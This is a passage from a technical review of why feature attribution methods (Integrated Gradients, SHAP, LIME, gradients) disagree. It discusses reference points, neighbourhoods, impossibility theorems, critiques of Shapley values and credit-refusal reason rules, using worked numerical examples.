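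The COMPAS results and the sign reversal of lstat described earlier both fit this account. On COMPAS, each feature's attributions correlated strongly across the methods that don't use plain gradients, even though the rankings conflicted. Leaving out the reference point would not solve the problem, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove with a model that always returns the same number, such as 5. No feature affects the output, so every share should be zero, but without a reference the shares would have to add up to 5.

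The most consistent conflicts in Krishna and colleagues' results were between plain gradients and contributions. A gradient has no reference point, so changing the reference point can't reconcile it with a contribution. Koenen and Wright put gradients in a separate group for this reason.

Occlusion and Shapley values treat interactions between features differently, so their results differ even with the same reference row. Koenen and Wright's simulations had no interactions or correlated features, so they don't show how much disagreement these cause in real tables. An analyst could measure this disagreement by giving every method the same reference rows and counting the conflicts that remain.

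### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a second explanation. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the network and differ in two respects: the altered rows they use and the error they minimise. With zero as the reference, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Altered rows | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
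| C-LIME | Normal noise added to the row | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added to the row | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, with noise approaching zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole row multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the number approaching 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Some features set to zero, with different weights for different sets | Outputs |

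For the example row, Integrated Gradients from zero gives (4.5, 1.5, 0) and gradient times input gives (6, 2, 0). They differ only because the first unit is inactive over the first quarter of the line, until the multiplier reaches 0.25. If the multiplier only ranges from 0.25 to 1, Integrated Gradients also gives (6, 2, 0).

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error of the best single linear model for the whole network. In the example network, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 is exact near the row (3, 1, 0), but at the average row it gives 4, while the network outputs 8. The proof works by finding a row where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem therefore rules out an explanation that is best in every neighbourhood,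 but it doesn't show how large the errors are on realistic rows.

In experiments on life expectancy and home-equity loan data, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, this should change the prediction little. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when these features were set to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added instead. This may help explain why benchmarks rank the methods so differently.

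Differences in neighbourhood do not explain every disagreement between methods. A linear model has the same formula everywhere, yet plain gradients and gradient times input give different attributions for it. Han and colleagues trace this difference to how the methods define the error rather than to the neighbourhood. Their framework also excludes DeepLIFT, so it doesn't explain why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can differ on a network with two hidden layers.

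For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Koenen and Wright consider the same methods unsuitable for dividing a prediction among the input features. Both are right, because Han and colleagues are concerned with sensitivity and Koenen and Wright with contribution, as in the earlier investment example.

### Equally good networks with different attributions

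Both explanations assume a single network, but retraining can also change an attribution. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions to explain why their attributions still differ. As its title indicates, it concludes that the difference comes from the type of model.

Correlated columns make such differences hard to avoid. If two columns, x1 and x2, always hold the same value, the formulas 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 give identical predictions, but a faithful ranking puts x1 first for the first formula and x2 first for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (apparently meaning without ties) when features are collinear.

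The preprint proposes averaging attributions over many trained networks, which would give the two columns equal importance. That makes sense for a researcher studying the data. But an applicant's refusal came from one particular network, and the average may not describe that network.

### An impossibility theorem

A more basic problem is whether an attribution can answer the questions that people ask of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, consider questions about how a network responds when one feature changes near a given row. Their theorem has four premises:

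1. The method is complete, so its shares add up to the prediction minus the average output for the reference rows.
2. The method is linear in a specific sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were explained alone.
3. Some reference values of the feature lie outside the range of changes that the question concerns.
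4. The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with different piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises, and ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the fourth. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both requirements here, but the theorem limits how much a user can infer from their output. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

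Complete attribution methods can assign a feature the same share in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small increase in that feature. Suppose Model A returns x and Model B returns 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2), which rises to 4 at x = 2 and then falls. Both return 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3. With zero as the reference, every complete method must therefore assign x a share of 3 in both models at x = 3. But raising x slightly above 3 raises the output of Model A and lowers that of Model B. Adding functions of other features doesn't change this share, because linearity keeps it at 3. The gradients with respect to x at x = 3 do distinguish the models, since they are +1 for Model A and −1 for Model B.

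Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases, each measured on the model where the user does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. The theorem proves that no rule based on the attribution can make the two add up to more than 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here.

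This is a worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong about half of all real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse (determining whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome) and to spurious feature detection (determining whether the output responds to a feature it should ignore).

NNexplainer is a partial exception. In a ReLU network without bias terms, its contributions equal those of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, but such networks are too restricted for the fourth premise. Dividing a feature's contribution by the feature's scaled value gives the exact gradient if that value isn't zero.

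### Does the problem occur in trained networks?

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small ReLU networks on each of five tabular datasets, including wine, credit approval and abalone age. They varied each numerical feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but only sometimes.

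The recourse test used a simple reading of the attributions, which takes a sufficiently large share to mean that raising the feature raises the output. This reading can fail even for a linear model, because the sign of a share also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below the reference. If the reference is the mean and values fall above and below it equally often, the sign is wrong half the time.

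This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the mean as its reference than with each column's minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the share has the same sign as the coefficient. A careful user would divide the share by the feature's distance from its reference, which corrects the error in linear models, but this division would not help with Models A and B, where the distance is 3 for both. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common misreading, but weaker evidence that the theorem's worst case is typical.

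### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the network on the relevant rows. To find out whether raising x2 from 1 to 2 would help in the example row, an analyst only needs to run the network once with x2 set to 2, which gives 9 instead of 6.

Questions about a whole range of values need more runs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the question is whether a change of up to δ can move the output by at least ε. With n randomly chosen values, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

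1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially when several features can change together, reaching an estimated total of roughly 20,000 for ten features. The method also requires access to the network, which a refused applicant doesn't have.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a model unless the user can assume that the model is simple or the explanation is stable nearby. It suggests providing additional information. One example would be a ReLU network's local formula with the limits of the region where it holds, as in OpenBox.

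### When the decisive feature gets a Shapley value of zero

Marques-Silva and Huang criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. They look for the smallest sets of entries that guarantee a prediction whatever the other entries are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can have a value of zero.

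A model with two yes-or-no features can do both at once. If x1 = 1, it returns 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, it returns 4 for x2 = 0 and 0 for x2 = 1. All four combinations are equally common, and the row to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Knowing x1 guarantees the output, so x1 is relevant. The feature x2 is irrelevant because it does not guarantee the output by itself and adds nothing once x1 is known. But x1 has a Shapley value of 0, because it changes the average output by −0.5 if it comes first and by +0.5 if it comes second. The Shapley value of x2 is −0.5, the average of its changes of −1 and 0. The features are independent, so the dispute over how to replace correlated features does not apply here.

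*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

Relevance and Shapley values measure different things. A feature that settles the result by itself can correctly receive a Shapley value of zero, because the value averages two opposite effects. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that such a zero would still mislead decision-makers, whatever its technical meaning. This argument is convincing, because few users would guess that a feature with a value of zero could matter so much. It is less clear how often such zeros occur in trained networks, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves that question to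 future research.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the trouble comes from treating an attribution as evidence for a claim that it doesn't support. Three claims need different evidence:

| Claim | How to check it | Example row |
|---|---|---|
| The network calculated its output in this way | Use the weights or the local formula | 2·3 + 2·1 − 2 = 6 |
| Changing an entry would change the output | Run the network on the changed row | x2 = 2 gives 9, x3 = 1 gives 6 |
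| Changing something in the world would change the outcome | Run an experiment or justify causal assumptions | The network alone can't answer this |

The second claim is about changing a single entry. To predict an applicant's score after her income actually rises, we would also need to know how the columns affect each other. Whether she would then be more likely to repay falls under the third claim.

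Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues analysed the eligibility rules of cancer trials. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. But a value near zero can be the average of large effects that cancel, as with x1 in the two-feature model. Removing a rule and recalculating the hazard ratio would directly test the rule's effect on the analysis, but it would not settle what would happen in a new trial.

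### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused credit applicant to specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. The Bureau can amend both the regulation and the commentary, so a lender has to check the version in force when it refuses an applicant.

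The rules do not prescribe an attribution method. The commentary's two comparisons described earlier are optional, and they suit a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. A network with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so the lender must choose how to divide the total among them.

Some methods fit the rules badly. If the example row were a refused applicant, gradient times input would give (6, 2, 0), which has no negative entry and so provides no reason for refusal. AGOP-IxG can't identify negative factors either, because its shares are unsigned. Conditional Shapley values can give a nonzero attribution to a column the network never used, which seems hard to reconcile with the requirement that the lender considered the factor.

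With the average row as the baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all make x2 the main negative factor. Occlusion gives x3 zero, while the other two methods give it a small negative share. A lender could therefore name one reason or two, depending on the method. The applicant might reasonably take the second reason as advice to raise x3, but raising x3 alone to its average wouldn't help her.

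### Stating the choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey want users to report the assumptions behind an attribution along with the result. They organise these assumptions into five choices:

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP, KernelSHAP |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, expected gradients |
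| Path | Along what route from the reference to the row? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered rows count as local? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the layers? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

They turn this scheme into a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. The five choices cover both reference points and neighbourhoods, so the scheme is broader than either explanation of the disagreement problem. It doesn't list the choice among equally accurate networks separately, although retraining can also change the attributions.

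A short report for the example row could read: "We applied Integrated Gradients to the output f along a straight line in 50 steps, starting from the average row (1, 2, 1), where f is 8. The shares are 2.44, −3.56 and −0.78. They add up to −1.90, and the exact difference in f is −2." A reader could use this to reproduce the numbers, see which row the example is compared with, and judge the approximation error.
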